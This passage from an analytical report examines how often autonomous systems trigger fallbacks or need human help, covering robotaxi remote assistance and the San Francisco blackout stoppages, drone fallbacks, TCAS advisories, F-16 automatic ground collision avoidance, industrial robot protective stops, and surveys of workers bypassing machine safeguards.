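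Waymo also attributes the falling rate per mile to improvements in its software. If the number behind the trend is immaterial, it is hard to see how the trend can be evidence of progress. The trend could also have other causes. Passenger trips in California grew longer from mid-2025, and *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) gives expansion into the suburbs and the start of freeway service as the likely reasons. Freeway miles probably produce fewer requests than miles on streets with double-parked vans and busy kerbs, so adding them would lower the rate even if the software stayed the same. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped using freeways across the United States on 17 November 2026, after California's ban, which may have raised the rate since then.

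May Mobility is right that the companies' figures aren't comparable, but the companies could publish their definitions along with the figures. Waymo argues that disclosure would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress. If so, the public could also learn something about that progress.

Of the seven replies, only Motional's gives numbers on what the requests were about. Its percentages show that static obstacles became a much smaller share of requests, but not how the total changed. If every other kind of request had stayed as common as in 2022, the total would have fallen by almost 90%, but if the total had stayed the same, the other kinds would have grown about ninefold.

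Markey's office concluded that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. This is fair for requests that a car cannot resolve without a person, but not for questions such as whether the back seat is clean. It would be more informative to report the two kinds of request separately, and perhaps also the share of requests during which the car had to stop and wait.

### What the staffing figures allow

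Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, told CNBC in November 2023 that its cars received remote assistance about once every four to five miles, and that these sessions took up 2 to 4% of the cars' time on the road. It added that the cars often sent a request before it was clear that they needed help. If the cars averaged 10 to 15 mph, the average session lasted roughly 20 to 70 seconds.

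Waymo has not published how often its cars request help, but an upper limit can be calculated from its staffing and mileage. According to the company's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, and the fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. The agents therefore work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week in total, or one hour for about every 340 miles driven.

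If an answered request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, an assumption within the range implied by Cruise's figures, agents who were never idle could each answer 120 requests an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives. Waymo gives about 400,000 rides a week, so that would be three or four answered requests per ride.

The true rate of answered requests is almost certainly lower, because agents who are busy every second cannot answer promptly, and some of the 70 agents belong to the team that deals with crashes and towing. But cars could make more requests than agents answer, because a request that the car quickly resolves by itself may take little of an agent's time. If nine out of ten requests took no agent time, the same agents could handle about 3.5 requests per mile.

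Waymo's small number of agents doesn't show that its cars request help less often than Cruise's did, although they may well do so. Even at Cruise's 2023 rate, with 30 seconds per request, Waymo's agents would be busy for only about 38 minutes of every hour.

There are too few agents on duty for them to be secretly driving the cars. If the fleet averages 15 mph, about 23 cars are moving for each agent.

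### The San Francisco power cut

Having enough remote agents for average demand is not much help when many cars send the same request at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent that it is safe to cross, then wait for the answer.

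Waymo (2026) described the evening in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services. The lights began to fail at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and agents fell behind. Some cars waited at junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

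Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", or almost two per car. The CPUC defines these as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. More than 96% ended with the car driving on autonomously, and in the rest, people had to retrieve the car manually. Waymo cautions that some of the stops were due to traffic or other drivers, and that only experts reviewing each stop could establish whether the car had needed help. It gave no figure for a normal Saturday, so the number of extra stops is unknown.

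According to Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles the CPUC filings, Waymo drove 8.4 million miles in California in December 2025, an average of about 272,000 a day. If it drove that distance on 20 December, the statewide rate was at least about one stop per 170 miles, counting only stops in the blackout area. The rate within that area must have been much higher.

The stops delayed emergency services and public transport. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others blocked public transport vehicles in seven incidents, causing a 41-minute delay in one of them. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent a total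 of more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold.

The city's worst period came after Waymo suspended its service, with the most reports between 6 and 8 pm. The two accounts also differ on how many cars emergency workers had to move. Waymo knew of two, while first responders documented at least four.

The city believes that its records greatly undercount the problem because its staff had more urgent things to do than fill in reports. Waymo's log supports this, since the city recorded only about one incident for every 38 stops in the log. Waymo's 96% figure doesn't take into account how long the stops lasted. A car that holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes and then drives away counts as having continued on its own, just like one that waits three minutes in an empty street.

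Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This should prevent the same queue from forming again, but cars will also cross some dark junctions without the confirmation they would previously have requested. A lower request count in the next power cut will not show whether they cross as safely. Zoox told Markey that it monitors its agents' workload in real time and can take robotaxis out of service or bring in more agents if the agents become too busy.

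### Stoppage data held by regulators

The CPUC should also have stoppage data for ordinary days. Its earlier rules required operators to report collisions, traffic citations and pickups too far from the kerb, but not details of stoppages. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* added a requirement to report these details in 2024.

Abdelhalim notes that the public versions of these reports are heavily redacted because operators claim confidentiality. They still show monthly trips and mileage. Waymo made about 13.8 million trips and drove 86 million miles in California between August 2023 and December 2025. But the public versions don't show the number of stoppages, so readers can't calculate a stoppage rate from them.

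The power cut figures became public only because Waymo chose to release them. At a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, it would not tell officials in public how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It published the total three weeks later but said it still claimed confidentiality for the data in its quarterly reports. Even the city's emergency planners cannot see how long the stops lasted or where they happened. SFMTA has asked the CPUC to reject confidentiality claims for data on stoppages on public roads.

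California's DMV has required immobilization reports since September 2026. These may eventually provide another count, but probably a smaller one, because the DMV's definition may exclude cars that are waiting for an agent's answer. Many of the 1,593 stops in the power cut could be excluded for that reason.

### Bad advice and a harmful pullover

Even a complete count of help requests and stops would not show which ones helped and which made things worse. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a case from 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading passengers and sent remote assistance a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. After another vehicle had passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Six vehicles passed the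 bus in all, and nobody crashed.

The car had good reason to stop and request help, but the human agent's answer led it to break the law. This would look like a success in a log of requests, because the agent answered and the car continued. Waymo already had a problem with school buses that did not necessarily involve its agents. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the company issued a recall in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes by its cars that school year.

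Markey's office says that the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and it does. There is reason to expect the assurance to fail in such cases, because a car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist in the way, but has much less basis for rejecting an answer about something it could not determine itself. The office also wonders whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or had a slow connection. The first is unlikely given the agent's location, since Waymo's agents without American licences work in the Philippines. Waymo's typical delay to its American centres is only 150 milliseconds.

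In the most serious case, the stopping manoeuvre itself caused harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to review the crash, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over would have been a reasonable response to a side impact. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

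Waymo's cars are also designed to pull over when they detect a collision, whether or not an agent has confirmed it, according to the company's letter to Markey. In a later crash in Santa Monica, which the NTSB is also investigating, a Waymo car that had been travelling at 17 mph hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and an agent in Michigan called 911 before giving it directions to the kerb.

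## Emergency landings and collision avoidance in drones and aircraft

A driverless car in trouble can usually stop, but a drone falls if its motors stop. Drones therefore carry a series of fallbacks, each more drastic than the last, from hovering in place to opening a parachute. Two fallbacks on crewed aircraft are much better documented in public records. One warns airline pilots early of a possible collision, and the other takes control of a fighter jet at the last moment to keep it from hitting the ground.

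### From hovering to parachutes

The mildest fallback is to hold position. A drone that loses its radio link for a few seconds can hover, or circle if it has fixed wings, until the link returns. Waiting drains the battery, so a drone that holds too long may be unable to fly home. Holding also depends on good navigation, because a drifting position estimate makes the drone drift.

A drone normally returns home if its link stays down, its battery runs low or it crosses the boundary of its permitted area. Many drones climb first to clear buildings and trees, which brings them closer to crewed aircraft. The battery threshold is hard to set because the energy needed to get home depends on the wind. A drone 6 km from base that flies at 15 metres per second gets back in under 7 minutes in still air, but needs 10 minutes against a headwind of 5 metres per second. A threshold chosen for windy days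 will send the drone home earlier than necessary on calm ones.

A drone lands immediately when it may not be able to fly home, perhaps because the battery is nearly empty, a motor is failing or navigation has become unreliable. It can do little to choose a landing site at that point, so it may come down on a road, in a pond or on a playground.

A drone's last resort is to cut its power and, preferably, open a parachute. It does this when it is out of control, for example after a motor failure, or when it is about to leave the area where a crash would be tolerable. A drone that falls freely from 60 metres hits the ground at about 34 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. A parachute that slows it to 5 metres per second reduces the impact energy to about a fiftieth. But the descent takes 12 seconds, and in that time a wind of 8 metres per second carries the drone almost 100 metres sideways,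 possibly into traffic.

Cutting the power in flight is very hard to undo, so a fallback meant to make crashes safer can cause one if it triggers falsely. In December 2024, two Amazon test drones crashed in Oregon after their sensors wrongly indicated that they had landed and the software stopped the motors. Parachutes can also fail. A Matternet drone flying for Swiss Post crashed in Zurich in May 2019 after the line to its parachute broke.

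### Drone accidents and the FAA's new rule

Accidents like these don't give a trigger rate, because investigators look into crashes, not into drones that turn back with a low battery and land on their own pads. Dividing the known accidents of Zipline, Wing, Amazon or Matternet by their flights would give an accident rate. The trigger rate could be lower than that, because some drones crash without triggering a fallback, for example by flying into a crane they never detected.

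Calculating a useful trigger rate would require counts of holds, returns, emergency landings and parachute openings. These counts could soon be large even if the rates are low. *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities* (Gunn, 2026) reported that Amazon was extending its service to nearly 500 American cities. If an operator made 10,000 flights a day and one in 500 ended in an early return, it would have 20 early returns a day.

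American drone operators' reporting duties will depend partly on Part 108, a rule that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is preparing for routine flights beyond the operator's line of sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial operators now need an individual waiver for such flights. The FAA published its proposal in August 2025 and sent the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that its substance was not yet public. The rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Until the FAA releases the text, operators will not know their final reporting duties, including whether they must report fallbacks that end safely.

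The rule could also change how often drones take evasive action. The proposal would in some circumstances require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones, except near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. If a drone detects other aircraft only by their broadcasts, an aircraft that doesn't broadcast will never trigger its avoidance system. The drone's log would then show few triggers partly because the drone could not detect some of the traffic. Ryan reports that the FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026, and that a later Government Accountability Office report found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

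### How often airliners receive collision warnings

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. When another aircraft gets fairly close, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, which only alerts the crew. If a collision looks possible, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend, level off or keep the vertical speed within a limit. Here the policy is the crew following their air traffic control clearance, the monitor is TCAS, and the fallback is a pilot obeying the resolution advisory.

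Drozdowski (2021), in *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*, counted resolution advisories for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, in a year of pre-pandemic radar recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe. He also collected figures from several airlines' on-board recorders.

| Event | Source of the count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution advisory, all flights | Radar, 9.02 million flight hours | One per 7,259 flight hours |
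| Resolution advisory, short and medium haul | Airlines' recorders | One per 2,475 to 3,603 flights, or 3,400 to 6,691 flight hours |
| Resolution advisory, long haul | Airlines' recorders | One per 1,047 to 1,053 flights |
| Traffic advisory, short and medium haul | Airlines' recorders | One per 10 to 16 flights |

The airlines' hourly rates are higher than the radar rate. Radar picks up these messages only every few seconds, so it may miss the shortest advisories, and the airlines that supplied data may not be typical. Long-haul crews receive two to three times as many resolution advisories per flight as short-haul crews, but their flights are much longer. If the average long-haul flight lasts eight hours, these crews receive about one advisory per 8,400 hours, a lower rate than short-haul crews.

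These rates depend heavily on traffic. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) put the rate of close encounters in the United States at one per 61 flight hours, compared with one per 432 hours in European studies. These encounters seem to be a much broader category than resolution advisories, and the American and European definitions may differ, but the sevenfold gap is a reason not to apply one region's alert rate to another. When the pandemic reduced air traffic, resolution advisories in Europe fell to between 25 and 30% of their earlier number.

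### Why most American advisories were unnecessary

The International Civil Aviation Organization calls a TCAS resolution advisory unnecessary if the system worked to specification but there was no risk of collision. By that standard, most advisories in the United States were probably unnecessary. In *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, Olszta and Olson (2011) examined 36,689 advisories recorded in 2008 and 2009 around Boston, Philadelphia, New York and Dallas, and in Southern California. They linked about three-quarters to normal and safe separation between aircraft.

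About 66% of these advisories occurred because the spacing that American controllers use is smaller than the TCAS vertical threshold. Controllers can keep an airliner 500 feet above or below a small aircraft that is navigating by sight, but the threshold is at least 600 feet. If the two pass close enough horizontally, TCAS will issue an advisory even though both are where they should be.

Another 7% involved aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet above or below each other. TCAS doesn't have the level at which the crew plans to stop, so it assumes the current climb or descent will continue. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute would reach the other's height only 30 seconds after passing its planned level. If TCAS used the planned level, it could avoid many of these advisories, but it might then alert the crew too late when they forgot to level off.

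The designers of TCAS chose to have it alert crews when aircraft are 500 feet apart. If one aircraft suddenly climbed or descended, there would be very little time to react, so they wanted the crew to know in advance which way not to go. In 90% of the cases where both aircraft were level and 500 feet apart, TCAS issued only a "monitor vertical speed" advisory, which a pilot can follow by staying level. Only about 15% of the advisories linked to normal spacing were instructions to climb or descend. Most of the unnecessary advisories therefore caused little disruption, and counting all advisories equally exaggerates their effect.

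The three-quarters figure is an estimate, because Olszta and Olson sorted the encounters automatically by geometry and did not judge the danger of each one. It probably doesn't hold for Europe. "Monitor vertical speed" advisories made up 40 to 45% of all advisories in earlier American monitoring but only about 13% of first advisories in Drozdowski's data, which suggests that 500-foot spacing triggers far fewer advisories in Europe.

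Traffic advisories have always been more frequent. In an early trial, the UK Civil Aviation Authority recorded one every 2.1 flight hours, mostly in routine circumstances.

### How often pilots comply

TCAS advisories work only if pilots follow them. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) measured how often pilots did so in the same European radar data, excluding advisories shorter than eight seconds. By the standard industry test, pilots were following 38% of advisories correctly after eight seconds. Among advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds, pilots were following 55% correctly after 12 seconds.

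A pilot who does everything right can still fail the eight-second test by a tenth of a second, because pilots have five seconds to react and an aircraft in level flight then needs about 3.1 seconds of normal acceleration to reach the required rate of descent. Michalski and Drozdowski devised a second test that allows for this, which 55% passed after eight seconds and 54% after 12. Around 30% more were moving in the right direction but too weakly.

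Compliance was lowest when advisories required the most action from the pilot. For instructions to climb or descend, it never exceeded 33% under any of the tests used. Pilots also responded correctly to fewer than half of the follow-up advisories that strengthened or reversed the first one, although there were fewer than 30 of these. Compliance was poor at high altitude too, so the common belief that pilots ignore advisories at low altitude because they can see the other aircraft does not account for all of the noncompliance.

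The study did not investigate the reasons. Training may be one, since the *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots practised some of the rarer and more demanding advisories only about 30% of the time. Frequent unnecessary advisories may be another, but these data aren't enough to tell.

Across 122,068 airline flights over 14 days, TCAS was off, broken or missing on 1.4% of flights, and on another 0.6% it was in a mode that gives only traffic advisories. Crews may have a legitimate reason to select that mode, such as an engine failure, but Michalski and Drozdowski believed that most of these cases were mistakes. An aircraft in either condition gives no resolution advisories, so it would make its fleet's average rate look better.

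MIT Lincoln Laboratory estimated that the current version of TCAS reduces the risk of a near-collision with an aircraft that lacks the system to about 12% of what it would otherwise be. The estimate is based on modelled encounters, and more of the risk would remain if real pilots responded slowly or not at all.

### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path touches the ground profile on the map, the system activates without waiting for the pilot to respond. According to Air Force Reserve Command, it then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

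The designers made the F-16's automatic pull-up trigger as late as possible because fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose. An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second would lose about 140 metres of height during a steady 5 g pull-up. The jet descends 100 metres every second before the pull-up, so a system that triggered one second earlier would act at 240 metres, and one that triggered two seconds earlier would act at 340. A pilot who planned to finish an attack and pull up at 200 metres could do so only with the latest setting.

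FlightGlobal describes an F-22 crash that killed test pilot David Cooley. He almost lost consciousness during a hard turning manoeuvre and recovered too late to pull out of the dive. Auto GCAS, which his aircraft did not have, would not have interrupted the manoeuvre and would have activated only when the nose was about 70 degrees below the horizon.

The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure in tests that ended in 2010, according to Air Combat Command. If those tests were representative, the chance of failure on any one pull-up is probably below about 1 in 560. The system entered service in September 2014 and has since saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, according to an undated count on the US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

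The evidence on unwanted activations is much weaker. A pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, said that his squadron had three in 1,000 flight hours. With so few events, the true rate could be anywhere from about a fifth of that to three times as high. Pilots also complained early on about pull-ups during strafing, when they dive to fire at targets on the ground. The quoted pilot said that these happened only to pilots who came in too slow and shallow or too fast and steep, so some of the activations that pilots called nuisances may have been justified.

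The F-16's rate of one unwanted pull-up per 333 hours is still more than 20 times the European rate for all TCAS resolution advisories. Triggering late makes a pull-up less likely in any given dive, but an F-16 spends far more of its time near the ground than an airliner spends near other aircraft.

By a rough estimate, the system made over 90 unwanted pull-ups for every save. It had four saves by May 2016, when more than 600 F-16s carried it. If an average of 300 aircraft had it over those 20 months and each flew 250 hours a year, they flew about 125,000 hours, or about 31,000 per save. The estimate applies the squadron's rate of unwanted pull-ups to those hours. The fleet figures are assumptions and one squadron is a poor sample, so the ratio could easily be several times too high. Still, it fits badly with the test pilot's prediction that a single false pull-up would make pilots turn the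 system off. Mark Skoog of NASA, who worked on the system for years, told Space Daily that pilots' opinion of it reversed completely within weeks of its introduction.

### When to fire

TCAS triggers much earlier than Auto GCAS, largely because it has to allow five seconds for a pilot to react. In that time, two airliners approaching head-on at 250 metres per second each get 2.5 km closer. The other aircraft may also change course. Auto GCAS can wait longer because it acts immediately and the ground doesn't move.

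The consequences of a false trigger matter as much. An unneeded "monitor vertical speed" advisory takes only a few seconds of a crew's attention, so TCAS can issue thousands of them for each collision it prevents and still be worth having. But an unneeded 5 g pull-up ruins an attack and might put the jet in another aircraft's way.

Engineers can sometimes avoid part of the trade-off between protection and nuisance activations by improving the system's predictions. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, small changes to Auto GCAS after 2010, including adjustments to how it predicts the flight path and how much height it keeps in reserve, both widened its protection and reduced its potential for nuisance activations. A drop in the trigger rate is a good sign when it follows a change like this, but it may only mean more missed hazards if someone moved the threshold.

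Drones can trigger mild fallbacks early and drastic ones late, much as TCAS issues a traffic advisory long before a resolution advisory. Short-haul airlines recorded between 164 and 238 traffic advisories for each resolution advisory, so a combined count would almost completely hide the serious events. Holds and parachute openings need separate counts for the same reason. However, a parachute can't be triggered as late as a fighter's automatic pull-up, because it needs height to open. If a drone loses all its motors at 60 metres and the monitor takes two seconds to confirm the failure, the drone has already fallen 20 metres.

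## Protective stops in industrial robots

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can stop in the middle of a task without crashing or blocking traffic. A single false trigger therefore does little harm, and safety standards require robots near people to stop early. But each stop delays production, and workers frustrated by frequent stops sometimes disable the safeguard.

### The protective separation distance

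Robots that share space with people commonly use one of two safeguards. *Power and force limiting* keeps any contact too gentle to cause injury. *Speed and separation monitoring* prevents contact by slowing or stopping the robot when someone approaches. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the usual layout for speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot runs at full speed while a person is in the outer zone, slows when they enter the middle zone and stops when they enter the inner zone.

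The stopping boundary depends on the *protective separation distance*, the shortest distance the standards permit between a person and any dangerous moving part. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, absorbed that specification and put the formula in a binding annex, according to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The distance is

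$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Suppose a robot arm is moving towards a person at 1 metre per second. The arm takes 0.15 seconds to react and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, so it needs another 0.4 seconds to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.4) | 0.88 m |
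| $S_r$ | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.15 | 0.15 m |
| $S_s$ | How far the robot moves while braking | 1² ÷ (2 × 2.5) | 0.20 m |
| $C$ | How far a body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | Assumed | 0.20 m |
| $Z_d$ | Uncertainty about the person's position | Assumed | 0.04 m |
| $Z_r$ | Uncertainty about the robot's position | Assumed | 0.01 m |
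| $S_p$ | Protective separation distance | Sum | 1.48 m |

The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second is the standard assumption when the sensor does not measure the person's speed. The reaction time and braking rate come from *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026). The values of the last three terms are invented, but they add up to that paper's 0.25-metre margin.

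The person's movement makes up more than half of the required separation distance, so a robot that takes a long time to stop needs a lot of room even if it moves slowly. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives a distance of about 0.8 metres for a small UR3 arm moving at 0.5 metres per second. The arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop, and a person walks 0.64 metres in that time.

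Small errors in the stopping figures can therefore matter. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a separation distance of just 0.236 metres for a larger UR10e arm moving at 5 metres per second, before allowing for the sensor. It assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and within 0.05 metres. But an arm that brakes steadily from that speed in 0.1 seconds travels 0.25 metres, which would bring the total to about 0.44 metres.

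### Faster robots and slower sensors

If the robot in the example moves at 2 metres per second, it takes twice as long to brake and covers four times the distance while braking. The person also has more time to walk towards it. The separation distance rises from 1.48 to 2.87 metres.

A slower sensor has a similar effect. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) counts the time needed to detect a worker, including any cloud processing, as part of the robot's reaction time. In the example, an extra 0.2 seconds of delay adds 0.52 metres, because the person and the robot both keep moving.

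To see how this affects the trigger rate, suppose 30 people an hour walk past the robot, and their closest distances to it are spread evenly between 1 and 3 metres. Because the sensor measures only distance, the monitor has to treat each person as if they were heading for the robot.

| Robot speed | Reaction time | Separation distance | Stops per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.15 s | 1.48 m | 7 |
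| 1 m/s | 0.35 s | 2.00 m | 15 |
| 2 m/s | 0.15 s | 2.87 m | 28 |

All three rows have the same task policy and the same people. Every stop is false in the sense that the passer-by was never going to touch the robot. The difference between the first and last rows would be smaller if stops were counted per part made, since the faster robot gets more done between stops.

A better monitor can prevent many of these stops. Parma and colleagues simulated an arm doing a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds (just over four hours) near a person whose movements they had recorded earlier. The arm completed 41 laps of its route under the standard rule, and 789 with a controller that used the person's acceleration to predict how close they would come.

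That comparison slightly overstates the predictive controller's advantage, because the robot reached all the points on its route under the standard rule but only 93% under the predictive controller. In a test on a real arm, the arm was also sometimes still moving towards the person when the predicted gap was already below the minimum. Parma and colleagues call this potentially hazardous and suggest a larger margin, which would undo some of the time savings.

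Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 standard replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application" because safety depends on the whole installation. The stop rate also depends on the whole installation, so a buyer cannot infer it from the robot's specification without knowing the sensor, the task and how many people walk past.

### Stops, faults and failed grasps

A robot's log may contain several largely unrelated kinds of interruption. A protective stop is automatic, and the robot can often resume by itself once the person who triggered it leaves. An emergency stop happens when someone presses a button because something looks wrong, and the robot stays off until a person resets it. A fault is a breakdown, such as a failed motor or a lost connection. The robot may also drop or jam a part, and a person has to fix the problem.

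Only human recoveries after a failed task indicate much about the policy's skill, and even these leave out failures that the robot corrects by itself. *Stow* (2025) describes a warehouse robot that packs items into fabric bins. If an item collides with something on the way in, belts in the gripper run backwards to retrieve it, and the robot returns it to the queue. A policy that fails often but recovers well could need very little human help.

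Published definitions of an "intervention" tend to mix safety stops with task failures. *Habilis-β* (2026), which tests a robot control model in continuous runs that typically last an hour, counts an intervention whenever the robot exceeds a task's time limit or an operator aborts the run, so an emergency stop pressed out of caution counts the same as a robot that cannot pick up its part.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the intervention rate differently, as the average share of time steps during which an intervention is active. Robots can rank in opposite orders under the two definitions. For example, over one hour, a robot that stops once for six minutes has one intervention and a rate of 10%, while a robot that stops 12 times for five seconds each has 12 interventions and a rate of 1.7%. The paper also warns that the rate is highly sensitive to the monitor's threshold,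 and recommends publishing details of the monitor alongside the rate.

### Rates from factories and warehouses

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent figures for a shared workspace. It describes a two-armed robot that inserted and soldered cables on an electric motor line at Neuromeka, the South Korean robot maker where all the authors work. The robot ran without a fence for 5 hours 10 minutes and produced 108 motors. A laser-based sensor monitored the area, and the robot stopped if anything entered its workspace. It slowed to 70% of normal speed if someone was in a surrounding strip 0.3 to 0.6 metres wide.

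Kim and colleagues write that these responses occurred repeatedly as workers loaded and unloaded material. Their timings allow a rough estimate of the time lost. Without safety pauses and slowdowns, each motor took 159 seconds on average, so 108 motors should have taken about 4 hours 46 minutes. The remaining 24 minutes, or 8% of the run, went on pauses, slowdowns and anything else that delayed the robot. A worker needed to load or unload about every 12 to 15 minutes. If these visits caused all the lost time, each one delayed the robot by about a minute.

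The stop rate also depended on how Neuromeka trained the monitor, which is a neural network. When the team trained it only in simulation, it tended to detect obstacles where there were none. They corrected this with less than eight minutes of real sensor data, recorded while nobody was near the robot. The monitor is a research prototype without safety certification, so a certified system might need wider zones and stop more often.

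In the same run, the policy failed at two of the 324 cable operations, and a person had to repair each one, which took about 47 seconds. That is about 6 failures per thousand operations, although with only two failures the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 22 per thousand. Both times, the robot wrongly registered the cable as fully inserted and did not ask for help, so a log of its requests would have missed the failures. A worker found them during routine inspection.

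Parma and colleagues report on a less visible fallback, in which their controller repeats the previous command when it runs out of time to calculate a new one. This happened in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about seven times an hour at the controller's rate of 500 cycles a second.

Companies have published more about how much their humanoid robots work than about how often people intervene. According to Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, its robot loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in over 1,250 hours at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. BMW Group gives matching figures. Figure AI defined an intervention as a person having to pause or reset the robot, and its goal was zero per shift. It says it logged every intervention, but it did not publish the count. At ten hours a shift, one intervention per shift would have meant about 125 in total,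 or 1.4 per thousand parts.

The robot loaded three parts per cycle, so it averaged one cycle every 150 seconds, while BMW's line required it to be able to complete one in 84. It may have spent the extra time waiting for the rest of the line, or it may have been stopped for some of it. Figure's descriptions also call for caution. In February 2025 its chief executive, Brett Adcock, spoke of a "fleet" doing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until March a robot had only practised outside production hours, and that by then a single robot was doing the same limited job during production.

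Warehouse companies probably have much better data. According to Brightpick's *How Reliable Is Robotic Picking in Real Warehouse Operations?*, when one of the company's robots cannot pick an item, the software passes the task to a remote operator or sends the container to a person at a manual station. Brightpick uses every intervention as training data, so it must record them. Exotec, another maker of warehouse robots, says it continuously tracks its systems' reliability measures. Neither company appears to have published an intervention rate per thousand picks. Companies that run delivery robots on pavements also do not appear to have published interventions per mile in a form outsiders could check.

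### Why workers bypass safeguards

The best evidence on how people respond to obstructive safeguards comes from Germany's accident insurers, though it mostly concerns machines such as presses and lathes. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) draws on 940 questionnaires, about two-thirds of them from inspectors and company safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that just under 37% of protective devices were bypassed permanently or temporarily, while the safety specialists estimated just under a third.

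This figure is an average of opinions, although the insurers' later report presents it as the study's finding about machines. Apfeld and colleagues considered a full count but decided it would be far too expensive, since the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 companies.

Of the reasons given in the survey, 43% concerned time, including faster work, pressure to perform and higher output. Inspectors also examined 202 machines with bypassed devices. Theyselected these machines because of the bypassing, so the sample doesn't indicate how common it was. Disabling a device took about 12 minutes on average. Workers often did it for one job, such as setup, and in more than two-thirds of those cases they left the device disabled during automatic operation. On about 30 to 40% of the machines where workers had bypassed a device for setup or automatic operation, there was no safe way to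 do the work without bypassing it.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a follow-up survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that workers bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines, and on 10% permanently. For wood and metalworking companies, the figure was 39.6%. The first survey asked about devices rather than machines. A machine with five devices counts as bypassed if one of them is, so the same behaviour produces a higher figure per machine. Bypassing may therefore have declined even though the figures show no improvement, and 57% of respondents believed it had become less common over the previous decade. The insurers recruited respondents partly through safety events and social media, which may have attracted people who were already worried about the problem.

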